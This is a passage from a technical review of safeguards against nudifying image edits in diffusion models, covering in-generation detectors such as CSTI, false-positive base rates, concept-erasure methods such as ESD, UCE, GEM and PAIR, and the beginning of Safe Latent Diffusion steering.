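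A latent safety probe skips the decoding. Han and Lee trained a small network to predict, from the estimated clean latent ẑ₀, the score that NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool would give the decoded picture. The probe's AUC was 0.96 on ordinary generations and fell to between 0.83 and 0.91 when an attacker optimised the latent against the system. These figures measure agreement with the two checkers, so the probe can reproduce their mistakes and still score well. Han and Lee use the probe to steer generation away from unsafe content instead of stopping generation.

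All four detectors estimate whether the emerging picture itself is unsafe, as an output classifier does with a finished one. In an editor, they would have the same difficulty as that classifier with a beach photograph that the user only wants to brighten.

### How CSTI isolates the effect of the prompt

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI). Classifier-free guidance already requires the generator to run its network with and without the prompt at every step, and CSTI measures the difference between the two runs.

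CSTI first takes the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes, from one fixed layer in both runs. It subtracts those without the prompt from those with it:

Dₜ = Hₜ(p) − Hₜ(∅)

Here p is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt, and t is the step. Both runs start from the same noisy latent, so much of what the network computes regardless of the prompt should cancel.

The activations form a grid with many positions, and each position has a value for every channel, the network's equivalent of a colour channel. CSTI reduces each channel j to two numbers, its mean and its root mean square (RMS), over the N positions u:

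μⱼ = (1/N) · Σᵤ Dⱼ(u)

ρⱼ = √[(1/N) · Σᵤ Dⱼ(u)² + η]

The constant η is tiny and only keeps the calculation stable. The mean has a sign, so it gives the direction in which the prompt moves the channel. The RMS measures the size of the movement regardless of sign. If a channel changes by (1, 1, 1, 1) at four positions, its mean and RMS are both 1. If it changes by (3, −3, 3, −3), the mean is 0 and the RMS is 3, so the mean alone would suggest that the prompt had no effect.

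CSTI repeats this at steps 5, 10 and 15 and joins the results:

x = [μ₅; ρ₅; μ₁₀; ρ₁₀; μ₁₅; ρ₁₅]

A layer with 1,280 channels gives 6 × 1,280 = 7,680 numbers. Li and colleagues fitted each detector on only 144 examples of the unsafe concept and 256 benign ones, which is too few to estimate 7,680 separate weights reliably. They therefore rescaled the numbers and compressed them to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most between examples. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, then gives the risk score

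s = w · v + b

where v is the compressed vector. The examples included no adversarial prompts. Every combination of generator and concept needs its own detector.

The last step sets the threshold, using n safe examples that played no part in the fitting. For a new score s, CSTI computes

p_safe = (1 + number of safe examples that score at least s) / (n + 1)

and stops the generation if the result is no larger than a chosen level α. Li and colleagues used n = 200 and α = 0.075. CSTI therefore stops a generation if at most 14 of the 200 safe examples scored as high, since 15/201 is just below 0.075 and 16/201 is above it. If harmless requests in use resemble the safe examples, this rule keeps the average false-positive rate at or below α.

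The rescaling, compression and classification are all linear, so the score is a projection of x onto one fixed direction, plus a constant. As in the section on measuring shifts, the mean of a difference is the difference of the means, so the part of the score that comes from the means is one run's score minus the other's. The RMS values do not reduce to a subtraction, because they depend on how the two runs differ at each position. At a 5% false-positive rate, CSTI caught 85.9% of the unsafe prompts with means alone, 82.6% with RMS values alone, and 94.5% with both.

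| Detector | What it measures | When | State or difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 | State |
| Wukong | Features inside the network | Step 10 | State |
| FlowGuard | Rough picture decoded from the noisy latent | Step 20 in the main test | State |
| Han and Lee's probe | Estimated clean latent | Every fifth step | State |
| CSTI | Activations with the prompt minus activations without it | Steps 5, 10 and 15 | Difference |

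### Detection, false alarms and time saved

Li and colleagues tested CSTI on five generators, with six collections of prompts for nudity and two for violence. Several of the collections are adversarial. For a fair comparison, they set every method's threshold so that it blocked 5% of 300 harmless prompts. The table shows the average share of nudity prompts that each method caught. GuardT2I was the best of three prompt filters on nudity.

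| Generator | CSTI | IGD | Wukong | GuardT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.2% | 94.4% | 83.1% | 58.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97.2% | 92.0% | 88.2% | 58.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97.6% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 59.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 93.5% | 71.0% | 76.5% | 62.4% |
| Z-Image | 96.0% | 75.0% | 81.6% | 59.4% |

The weakest prompt filter, a plain text classifier, caught 22%. CSTI averaged 92.5% on violence. Its worst result on nudity was 78.4%, for one set of adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

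CSTI has a large and consistent advantage over prompt filters, but its advantage over IGD and Wukong is less certain. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it leads IGD by less than four percentage points. The gap is widest on the last two generators, which are transformers. Their developers had tested IGD and Wukong only on Stable Diffusion's older network design, so the two methods may have needed more adaptation to transformers than they received. This makes it hard to tell how much of CSTI's lead comes from the subtraction.

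An operator also could not set the 5% threshold in advance, because Li and colleagues chose it using the harmless test prompts. With the threshold from its own calibration, CSTI blocked 4.2% of harmless prompts on average, below the 7.5% limit. But versions that used only one of the three steps blocked between 10.4% and 15.9% on average under the same procedure. If the calibration prompts had been representative of the test prompts, these averages should have stayed near or below 7.5%. An operator should therefore check the false-positive rate on its own traffic, even when the method comes with a guarantee.

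The signal appears early. Step 5 alone caught 88.4% of the nudity prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. Combining the three steps mainly reduced false alarms.

Ordinary harmless prompts are an easy test, so Li and colleagues also used OVERT-mini, a benchmark of harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. They adapted each trainable detector with 200 examples from the benchmark, then tested it on 1,600. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each method blocked. DAG looks for harmful concepts in the generator's attention maps.

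| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 5.27% | 8.25% |
| DAG | 7.78% | 8.11% |
| IGD | 15.78% | 16.24% |
| Latent Guard (prompt filter) | 16.38% | 14.20% |
| Wukong | 20.38% | 18.21% |
| GuardT2I (prompt filter) | 32.50% | 26.13% |
| Text classifier | 38.43% | 38.43% |

CSTI and DAG do much better than the others, but Li and colleagues report only false positives for this test. A detector can reduce false positives simply by flagging fewer prompts, so we would also need to know how many unsafe prompts the adapted versions still caught.

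Stopping at step 15 reduced the running time by 61% to 72%. On Stable Diffusion XL, it fell from 6.6 to 1.9 seconds. This saving applies only to the generations that CSTI stops, because accepted requests run to the end.

### From prompts to edits

A text-to-image generator has one condition, the prompt, so there is only one thing to subtract. An editor has two, the photograph p and the instruction c. Brooks and colleagues prepared InstructPix2Pix for this by removing the photograph from 5% of the training examples, the instruction from another 5%, and both from a further 5%. The finished model can therefore make predictions with either condition missing. Of the two guidance terms in the first section's formula, the instruction term is the one that isolates the requested change:

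ε(zₜ, p, c) − ε(zₜ, p, ∅)

Brooks and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 5 to 10 for this term and 1 to 1.5 for the photo term.

The equivalent of CSTI for an editor would use activations in place of the noise predictions:

Dₜ = Hₜ(p, c) − Hₜ(p, ∅)

The means, RMS values, linear classifier and calibration could stay the same, although the fitting examples would have to be edits.

The shift the detector measures depends on which run it subtracts. Suppose the mean of one channel rises with the amount of exposed skin. The invented values below compare two baselines for the two edits that end in a beach photograph.

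| Edit | No photo, no instruction | Photo only | Photo and instruction | Difference from the empty run | Difference from the photo-only run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photo brightened | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothed photo put in swimwear | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Subtracting the photo-only run lets a detector tell the two edits apart. If it subtracts the empty run instead, the difference still includes everything in the photograph, so both edits get the same value and the detector fails in the same way as an output classifier.

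Applying this method to editing is an inference, because there appears to be no published test of CSTI, or of a similar detector based on the instruction term, on an image editor. Research on ordinary editing gives it some support. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) describes the prediction from the photo alone as preserving the image, and the prediction from both the photo and the instruction as applying the edit. *Watch Your Steps* (Mirzaei, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) uses the difference between the predictions with and without the instruction to map where an edit belongs, and restricts changes to that area. This difference therefore helps locate the edit, but it is still unknown whether it also distinguishes undressing from other changes in the same place.

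The signal may be weaker in editing than in text-to-image generation. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that unsafe content in text-to-image generation enters from the prompt in the first few steps. In editing, it comes mainly from the reference image and keeps entering through most of the process, while the instruction has less influence. That pattern fits edits of already unsafe pictures, but in nudification the photograph is harmless and the request for nudity comes from the instruction. Even so, the timing may differ from text-to-image generation, and steps 5, 10 and 15 may not be the right ones for an editor.

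The baseline also changes from step to step, because both runs at step t start from the current latent, which already contains the instruction's effect from earlier steps. By step 15, the photo-only run may be working on a half-undressed body, and the instruction may then add little. Dₜ measures the instruction's effect at one step, whereas the edit shift measures the total change from the upload. This is a reason to include early steps and to combine several of them.

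For an editor that reproduces guidance in a single pass, such as the open-weight version of Kontext, the extra runs would add 10% to the computation if the detector used three of 30 steps. But such a model may never have been trained to work with an empty instruction, so the photo-only run might not be a meaningful baseline. Very fast generators leave less time to intervene. Z-Image-Turbo takes nine steps by default, so step 5 is past the halfway point.

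An operator could instead compute the edit shift itself from the estimated picture. Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-Shield*, do something similar to block copyrighted characters and the faces of particular people. They decode the estimated clean latent during generation, embed the result, and compare that embedding with stored embeddings of reference images. The AUC was about 0.85 on both generators tested. Processing took 79% less time than filtering finished pictures on Z-Image-Turbo, and 50% less on Qwen-Image.

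In an editor, the uploaded photograph x could serve as the reference. With f as the image encoder, the early edit shift would be

dₜ = f(decode(ẑ₀)) − f(x)

and the operator could project it onto the same concept direction u as before. This needs no second run of the network, so it would also suit editors without separate guidance runs. Its weakness is the blur of early estimates. Strong compression alone moved pictures a long way in CLIP's space, and blur could do the same. The operator could measure the average shift of harmless edits at each step and subtract it, but this too is untested.

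### What a 5% false-positive rate means for a million edits

A detection rate above 90% may not be enough if few requests are harmful. If 10,000 of one million edits (1%) are harmful, a detector that catches 95% of harmful edits with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 9,500 harmful edits and 49,500 harmless ones.

Harmful edits blocked: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500

Harmless edits blocked: 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500

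Share of blocks that are correct: 9,500 / (9,500 + 49,500) ≈ 16%

About five out of six blocked users would have asked for something harmless. The next table shows the share of blocks that are correct as the other two numbers vary, with the detection rate held at 95%.

| Share of edits that are harmful | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 75% | 97% |
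| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

The first row is close to the share of confirmed cases that Fontana and colleagues found among Grok's image conversations. A service not known for such edits would probably be nearer the bottom row.

Moving to the right in the table also means missing more harmful edits, because the threshold is stricter. Li and colleagues do not report how much detection CSTI would lose at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%, and their 300 harmless test prompts are too few to establish rates that low. Even if a detector blocked none of the 300, its true false-positive rate could be about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

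The calculation also weakens the case for stopping early. In the 1% example, the detector stops 59,000 of a million edits. If each stop saves two thirds of the computation for that edit, the total saving is about 4%, and most of it comes from refusing legitimate requests.

An operator could use the early score to choose which edits to examine more closely, and let those edits finish. A vision-language judge would then compare 59,000 pairs of pictures instead of a million. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless edits, the rate implied by Fontana and colleagues' count, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. It would block about 1,140 of the 49,500 harmless edits it examined. If it also recognised all 9,500 harmful ones, 89% of its blocks would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because edits that mislead the detector, such as those involving swimwear or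 art, are also more likely than average to mislead the judge.

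## Erasing a concept from a model's weights

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it can no longer move towards a harmful concept. A detector leaves the model able to make harmful pictures, so it has to catch every attempt. Erasure matters most for models with open weights, because users who run a model on their own machines can delete any filter around it, as Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEM*. But erasure does not affect copies of the original weights that people have already downloaded.

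According to a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, erasure methods assume that a model's internal representations keep different concepts at least partly separate. A detector that uses a concept direction relies on much the same assumption. The nudity tests below all start from a written prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about editing photographs.

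### ESD: training against the guidance direction

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). ESD works by reversing classifier-free guidance.

Let p(z) be the probability of a noisy latent z under the original model with an empty prompt, and p(c | z) the probability that z shows the concept c. The goal is a new distribution in which latents become rarer the more clearly they show the concept:

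p_new(z) ∝ p(z) / p(c | z)^η

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to z gives

∇ log p_new(z) = ∇ log p(z) − η · ∇ log p(c | z)

By Bayes' rule, the last gradient is itself a difference:

∇ log p(c | z) = ∇ log p(z | c) − ∇ log p(z)

At a given noise level, the predicted noise is proportional to the gradient of the log probability. The same relation therefore holds for the predictions, and it defines the training target:

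ε_target = ε\*(zₜ, ∅) − η · [ε\*(zₜ, c) − ε\*(zₜ, ∅)]

Here ε\* is a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training receives the concept as its prompt, and its weights change to reduce the squared error

L = ‖ε(zₜ, c) − ε_target‖²

In the first section's guidance example, the model predicted 0.2 without the instruction and 0.3 with it. With η = 1, the ESD target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the trained model reaches that target and still predicts 0.2 for an empty prompt, guidance with a weight of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.3 instead of 0.7, so prompting for the concept now pushes the picture away from it.

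ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and suits concepts tied to a name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear even when the prompt does not mention it. Both leave the text encoder and the image decoder unchanged. The loss has no term to preserve the model's predictions for other prompts, so harmless concepts can change too.

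### UCE: solving for the new weights directly

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) presents UCE, which changes two matrices in each cross-attention layer without training. One turns a word's embedding into a key, which determines where the word affects the picture, and the other turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there.

The operator chooses a set E of concepts to erase, a harmless substitute cᵢ\* for each concept cᵢ in E, and a set P of concepts to preserve. For either matrix, UCE finds the W that minimises

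Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ\*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

The first term makes the erased word produce the output of its substitute, and the second keeps the outputs of the preserved words. The third discourages any other change and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes, guarantees that the solution exists. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = [Σ_E W_old cᵢ\* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ + λ W_old] · [Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ + λ I]⁻¹

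A toy example shows why the preserved set matters. Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, with "nude" at (1, 0) and "person" at (0.6, 0.8). If W_old is the single row (4, 5), the output is 4 for "nude" and 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 for "person". The simplest way to bring the output for "nude" to 0 is to change the row to (0, 5), but this also lowers the output for "person" to 4. If the operator adds "person" to P and λ is negligible, the solution is (0, 8), which gives 0 for "nude" and keeps "person" at 6.4. However, the output for a third word at (0, 1) that is not in P rises from 5 to 8.

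UCE leaves all the other weights unchanged, including those the model uses to draw bodies. It cuts the link between certain words and certain content, but people may find other ways to generate that content, as they can with the other erasure methods.

### How researchers measure erasure

Most papers use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023. Many of the prompts do not ask for nudity. For example, *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) includes in its nudity test a prompt for an image, in the style of the painter Bouguereau, of an assassin striking his victim. I2P therefore tests for unrequested nudity as well as compliance with explicit requests.

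Researchers usually run NudeNet on the pictures, but some report the share of pictures with at least one detection, while others report the total number of body parts detected. Both figures depend on the confidence threshold and on which body parts the researchers include.

To check that the model still works, researchers generate pictures from ordinary captions and use two further measures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures by the average and spread of their features in an image-recognition network:

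FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set's features, and a lower FID means the sets are more alike. Most papers compare the generated pictures with real photographs, but Grebe and colleagues compare them with the original model's pictures, so their FID values are not directly comparable with those in most other papers. The CLIP score is the similarity between a picture and its caption, usually multiplied by 100.

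### Contrastive velocity matching in GEM

FLUX and the latest Stable Diffusion models are transformers that predict a velocity, v, instead of noise, ε. ESD is easy to adapt to them by replacing ε with v in its target. UCE does not carry over because these models have no separate cross-attention layers. Text and image tokens share one attention operation, as Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EraseAnything++*.

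GEM trains a copy of the model against two predictions from the frozen original. One is for the unsafe prompt c, and the other is for a safe prompt ĉ. The two distances are

d_pos = ‖v(xₜ, c) − v\*(xₜ, ĉ)‖

d_neg = ‖v(xₜ, c) − v\*(xₜ, c)‖

and the loss is

L = max(0, d_pos − η · d_neg)

Reducing this loss moves the new model's response to the unsafe prompt towards the safe prediction and away from the unsafe one. Suppose, in one dimension, that the safe velocity is 0 and the unsafe velocity is 4. The new model's response starts at 4, where the loss is 4 − 0 = 4. With η = 1, the value Grebe and colleagues used for nudity, the loss reaches 0 at the midpoint, 2, where the two distances are equal. The response therefore only has to be at least as close to the safe prediction as to the unsafe one.

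GEM builds on EraseFlow, which trains a model given the unsafe prompt to follow the whole sequence of latents that the safe prompt produces. Grebe and colleagues treat each step as a Gaussian with mean xₜ − Δₜ · v, where Δₜ is the step size, so making the safe sequence more likely means reducing the squared difference between the velocities at each step. When they replaced EraseFlow's loss with this simpler one, the share of unsafe pictures on I2P changed only from 9.8% to 8.5%. GEM adds the repulsion and trains on the first ten steps of each generation, which most influence what the picture shows.

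The table gives the share of pictures from FLUX.1 [dev] in which NudeNet detected nudity at a threshold of 0.6. The plain prompts are requests such as "a photo of a naked person".

| Method | I2P nudity prompts (931) | Pornography prompts | Plain prompts | FID from the original model | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 20.2% | 51.6% | 77% | 0 | – |
| UCE | 18.7% | 49.3% | 73% | 2.5 | 0:12 |
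| ESD | 17.6% | 46.9% | 56% | 4.1 | 32:26 |
| EraseFlow | 9.8% | 36.7% | 42% | 8.3 | 15:58 |
| GEM | 6.8% | 19.6% | 10% | 8.2 | 3:27 |

GEM removes much more than the older methods, but a fifth of the pornography prompts still produce nudity, and its ordinary pictures differ more from the original model's than ESD's do. FID cannot show whether these differences are harmful. Grebe and colleagues want tests with harmless prompts close to the erased concept. For example, a surfer at the beach should still wear normal beach clothes after the erasure.

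### Limiting the damage in EraseAnything++

EraseAnything++ trains for erasure and preservation together. Its erasure loss combines the flow version of ESD with a penalty on attention from the image to the erased word. Its preservation loss keeps the velocities for unrelated prompts the same. It also makes the attention features of "nude" resemble those of unrelated words and differ from those of synonyms such as "naked".

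A language model chooses the unrelated words, because FLUX's main text encoder, T5, represents single words poorly. When Fan and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", they got "lean", "deer" and "girl".

The two losses can conflict, since the weight change that best removes nudity may also damage other pictures. Let gₑ and gₚ be the gradients of the erasure and preservation losses. A training step moves the weights along −d, and EraseAnything++ requires that

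gₚ · d ≥ −τ

where τ is a small tolerance for damage. If d = gₑ meets this condition, the method uses it. Otherwise it adds just enough of the preservation gradient:

d = gₑ + λ gₚ, with λ = (−gₚ · gₑ − τ) / ‖gₚ‖²

For example, take gₑ = (3, −2), gₚ = (0, 1) and τ = 0.5. The product gₚ · gₑ is −2, which breaks the limit, so λ = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and d = (3, −0.5). The first coordinate stays the same, while the second, which would harm preservation, shrinks from −2 to −0.5. In practice, Fan and colleagues estimate λ from changes in the preservation loss, which avoids computing both gradients separately.

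NudeNet, again with a threshold of 0.6, detected 605 body parts in the pictures that the original FLUX.1 [dev] generated from all 4,703 I2P prompts, and 182 after erasure. FID against real photographs rose only from 21.3 to 21.7, and the CLIP score fell from 30.9 to 30.4.

These totals include body parts that few people would call nudity. Armpits, bellies and feet made up 377 of the original 605 detections. Without them, the method still reduced detections by about three quarters, from 228 to 58.

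UCE did even better in this test, with 173 detections, but its FID rose to 30.7. In GEM's test, UCE hardly reduced nudity and changed ordinary pictures little. Both teams used FLUX.1 [dev], but they probably adapted UCE to it in different ways. A weak result for an older method on a new architecture may therefore reflect the adaptation rather than the method.

### Rewarding safe pictures in FlowErase-RL

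*FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which generates pictures, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each prompt that asks for nudity, the model generates a group of pictures. The training software compares each picture's reward r with the group's mean and standard deviation:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

A picture with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely. The reward for nudity is

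r = neutral − 2 × sensitive + CLIP(picture, safe prompt)

A nudity classifier gives the first two values, and the last measures how well the picture fits the same prompt with the nudity removed. A picture with a neutral score of 0.9 and a sensitive score of 0.1 gets 0.7 before the CLIP term, and one with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 gets −1.4.

A second reward, for prompts unrelated to nudity, is higher for pictures that match their prompts and stay close to a stored reference picture. The training software chooses between the two rewards at random, and is more likely to choose the second when erasure is going well.

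The experiments used FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of FLUX. On the full I2P set, the number of detected body parts fell from 602 to 53, compared with 419 under ESD and 360 under the predecessor of EraseAnything++. The CLIP score on ordinary captions rose from 31.3 to 32.6, and FID improved slightly.

The counts for individual body parts are less reassuring than the total. Detections of bellies fell from 158 to 1. The drop counts as success under this measure, but it suggests that the model now covers or omits people even where a bare midriff would be harmless. Detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11. These numbers are small, but because the reward comes from an output classifier, training could carry that classifier's blind spots into the model.

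Quality also depends on the model. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method cut detections from 743 to 29, but FID rose from 34.9 to 56.4 and the CLIP score fell from 33.1 to 28.4. The paper also lists heavy computation and less varied images among the method's limits.

### Learning from matched unsafe and safe pictures

ESD trains the model to avoid nudity but gives it no specific alternative. Kim, Cha and colleagues argue that this is why ESD often changes the scene or the person as well. In their method, PAIR, the alternative is a clothed version of the same picture.

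The researchers first generated 1,100 nude pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and removed 27 in which the ImageGuard classifier detected no nudity. An image editor then dressed the person in each remaining picture. They kept the 1,000 pairs with the highest structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how well two pictures match in local brightness, contrast and pattern. Building the pairs took about 83 minutes on one graphics processor.

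Let a be the safe picture of a pair, b the unsafe one, and cₐ and c_b their prompts. PAIR adds noise to the latent of b to get zₜ, and uses the target

ε_target = ε\*(zₜ, cₐ, a) − η · [ε\*(zₜ, c_b, b) − ε\*(zₜ, cₐ, a)]

This is ESD's formula with the safe picture and its prompt in place of the empty prompt. The bracket is the difference between the unsafe and safe predictions for one scene. A detector estimates a concept direction from a similar shift between matched pictures, but PAIR computes this difference separately for every pair and noise level. An add-on called IP-Adapter feeds the pictures to the frozen model. A second phase of training uses only the prompts, since the finished model will receive only text.

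PAIR also restricts which weights can change. It trains a low-rank adapter, which represents the change to a weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices. Kim, Cha and colleagues chose a rank of 4, so a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix needs 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The number of trainable weights in the adapter is 0.05% of the model's total, while ESD retrained about 95% of the model's weights.

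The adapter is of a type called DoRA, which separates each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction. In earlier trials, larger changes in direction had gone with a greater loss of picture structure. PAIR therefore looks for directions that matter for nude pictures but not for clothed ones, in four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss for each column v and removes the part that lies along v, since that part would only change the column's length. If v = (1, 0) and the gradient is (3, 4), the remainder is (0, 4).
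2. It squares these remainders and averages them, separately for the unsafe and the safe pictures. The result, called Fisher information, measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight.
3. It divides the unsafe value by the safe one. A row of the matrix gets a high importance Iᵢ if changing it would affect nude pictures much more than clothed ones.
4. It chooses the starting values of B and A that minimise ‖diag(I)(W₀ − BA)‖², where W₀ is the original matrix, so the adapter best reproduces the important rows.

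PAIR then subtracts the starting BA from the frozen weights, so that the model as a whole is unchanged when training begins.

The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second column is the share of pictures from I2P prompts that ImageGuard classified as unsafe. SSIM, scaled to a maximum of 100, measures how similar each picture is to the one the original model made from the same prompt.

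| Method | Unsafe pictures | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.0% | 17.6 | 26.5 | – |
| SPM | 25.0% | 18.2 | 26.4 | 80.7 |
| ESD | 8.0% | 18.7 | 25.3 | 74.6 |
| AGE | 8.0% | 24.0 | 25.2 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 6.3% | 17.5 | 26.0 | 72.0 |
| PAIR | 2.7% | 16.9 | 25.1 | 75.1 |

PAIR left the fewest unsafe pictures, but its SSIM is only half a point higher than ESD's, and its CLIP score is the lowest in the table. A perfect SSIM would be undesirable, because dressing a nude person has to change the picture. SPM has the highest SSIM partly because it leaves so many pictures nude.

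Another experiment separated the effects of the loss and the adapter. With PAIR's adapter, replacing ESD's loss with the paired loss cut the unsafe share from 6.3% to 2.7%, while SSIM rose by only 0.1. With an ordinary low-rank adapter, the same change cut the share from 12.0% to 4.3%, but SSIM fell from 74.8 to 73.5. The matched pictures therefore helped mainly to remove nudity, and much less to preserve everything else.

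Fifty participants compared four methods on 50 pictures and chose PAIR's version 49.2% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The instructions put the removal of nudity first, so this preference is not a clean measure of preservation either. On two newer models, FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion XL, PAIR left fewer unsafe pictures than ESD. Its SSIM was higher than ESD's on FLUX.1 [dev] (79.3 against 77.0) but lower on Stable Diffusion XL (85.3 against 89.1).

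PAIR does not need many sensitive pictures. The unsafe share was 6.7% with 100 pairs and 3.3% with 500, and 10,000 pairs were barely better than 1,000. It also tolerated some bad pairs. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the pairs with identical or reversed ones, the unsafe share rose only to 3.3%, though it reached 11.3% when they replaced them all. An operator that has already collected matched pairs for a detector could reuse them for erasure.

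### When erasing nudity also erases people

Pictures of nudity nearly always show a person, so erasing nudity from a model can also erase the concept of a person. In the toy example for UCE, "person" lost more than a third of its output because its embedding overlapped with the one for "nude". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*.

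Each erased model was asked for pictures of a person. CLIP compared every picture with the word "person" and 80 unrelated object names. The person score is the share of pictures for which "person" was the best match.

| Method | Pictures with nudity | FID | Person score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2% | 14.1 | 0.97 |
| MACE | 0% | 12.7 | 0.95 |
| ReCARE | 0% | 13.9 | 0.94 |
| ESD | 3.2% | 13.8 | 0.89 |
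| UCE | 2.3% | 14.3 | 0.83 |
| AGE | 0.2% | 11.3 | 0.79 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.6% | 15.5 | 0.36 |
| STEREO | 0% | 17.8 | 0.11 |

STEREO removed all the nudity, but CLIP recognised a person in only about one picture in nine. Some of the other pictures contained figures too degraded to recognise. FID does not reliably reveal this problem. AGE has the best FID in the table, better than the original model's, but its person score fell by nearly a fifth. MACE and ReCARE show that this loss can be avoided.

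The exact scores are uncertain. When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, AdvUnlearn moved from second-worst to best, scoring 0.80, while the original model scored 0.47. This contradicts their description of the ranking as consistent across the two encoders. Human counts of the pictures correlated strongly with the CLIP-based scores (0.905 across several erased concepts). The general finding that some methods suppress people is therefore better supported than the ranking.

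ReCARE, their own method, protects the words that tend to accompany the erased one. It uses CLIP to find words that fit a set of nude pictures, and measures how much of each word's embedding e is left after removing the part along the target's embedding t:

r = ‖e − (e · t) t‖

With "nude" at (1, 0) and "person" at (0.6, 0.8), r is 0.8. A word such as "naked" would have a much smaller r. ReCARE groups the words and discards the group closest to the target, because keeping it would preserve nudity, and the group furthest away, because it is irrelevant. After further pruning, it trains the model to erase the target while keeping its original predictions for the remaining words.

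This drawback could be worse for a photo editor than for a general image generator, because many of the photographs people edit show people. An operator would have to test the model after erasure on ordinary portraits, sportswear and beach pictures, as well as on general captions.

### A forbidden destination

Erasure makes a kind of picture hard to produce, whatever the starting photograph, so it makes much the same mistakes as an output classifier on the four edits discussed earlier. An editing model with nudity erased could not undress a person, but it would probably also fail to restore a scanned nude, because it could no longer draw a naked body. It could still put a clothed colleague in a bikini. Erasing swimwear as well would prevent that edit, but might damage the holiday photograph that a user only wants to brighten.

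A model with a concept erased may return a painting with clothes added or a distorted figure without warning, whereas a user whose request is blocked at least knows that something went wrong. Erasure also leaves the operator with no score to review if the user complains.

The training target could in principle take account of the photograph. For an editor with photograph p and an instruction c to undress someone, the equivalent of ESD's target would be

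ε_target = ε\*(zₜ, p, ∅) − η · [ε\*(zₜ, p, c) − ε\*(zₜ, p, ∅)]

Training the editor against the change an instruction makes to a given photograph might not affect the editor's ability to restore photographs. None of the methods above trains the editor this way. Such training could still make the editor worse at drawing nudity in general, because the editor uses the same weights for every edit.

Like a detector's measurements, even this target would include no information about consent, so an adult editing her own picture would get the same result as a stranger editing it. An operator that uses a removable adapter could switch it off for verified adults or museums, but would then have to decide who qualifies and would again need a detector for the unerased model.

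## Steering a model away from a concept as it generates

Steering corrects a model's predictions or activations while it generates a picture and leaves its weights unchanged. An operator can therefore set the strength for each request, or turn steering off for a particular user, such as a museum. People who run an open model themselves can turn off steering, just as they can turn off a filter, so it mainly suits hosted services.

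### Subtracting an unsafe prediction

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, presented the best-known early method, along with the I2P prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) runs the network a third time at every step, with a description q of what to avoid. The default description is a list of twenty terms, including "sexual" and "nudity". SLD then subtracts a correction γ inside the usual guidance formula:

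ε̃ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(zₜ, q) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

The bracket in the second line is the direction in which the unsafe description would push the picture. The scale μ has a separate value for each number in the latent:

μ = min(1, s · |ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, q)|) if ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, q) < λ, and 0 otherwise

(The published formula has a maximum instead of a minimum, but the text describes a cap at 1.)

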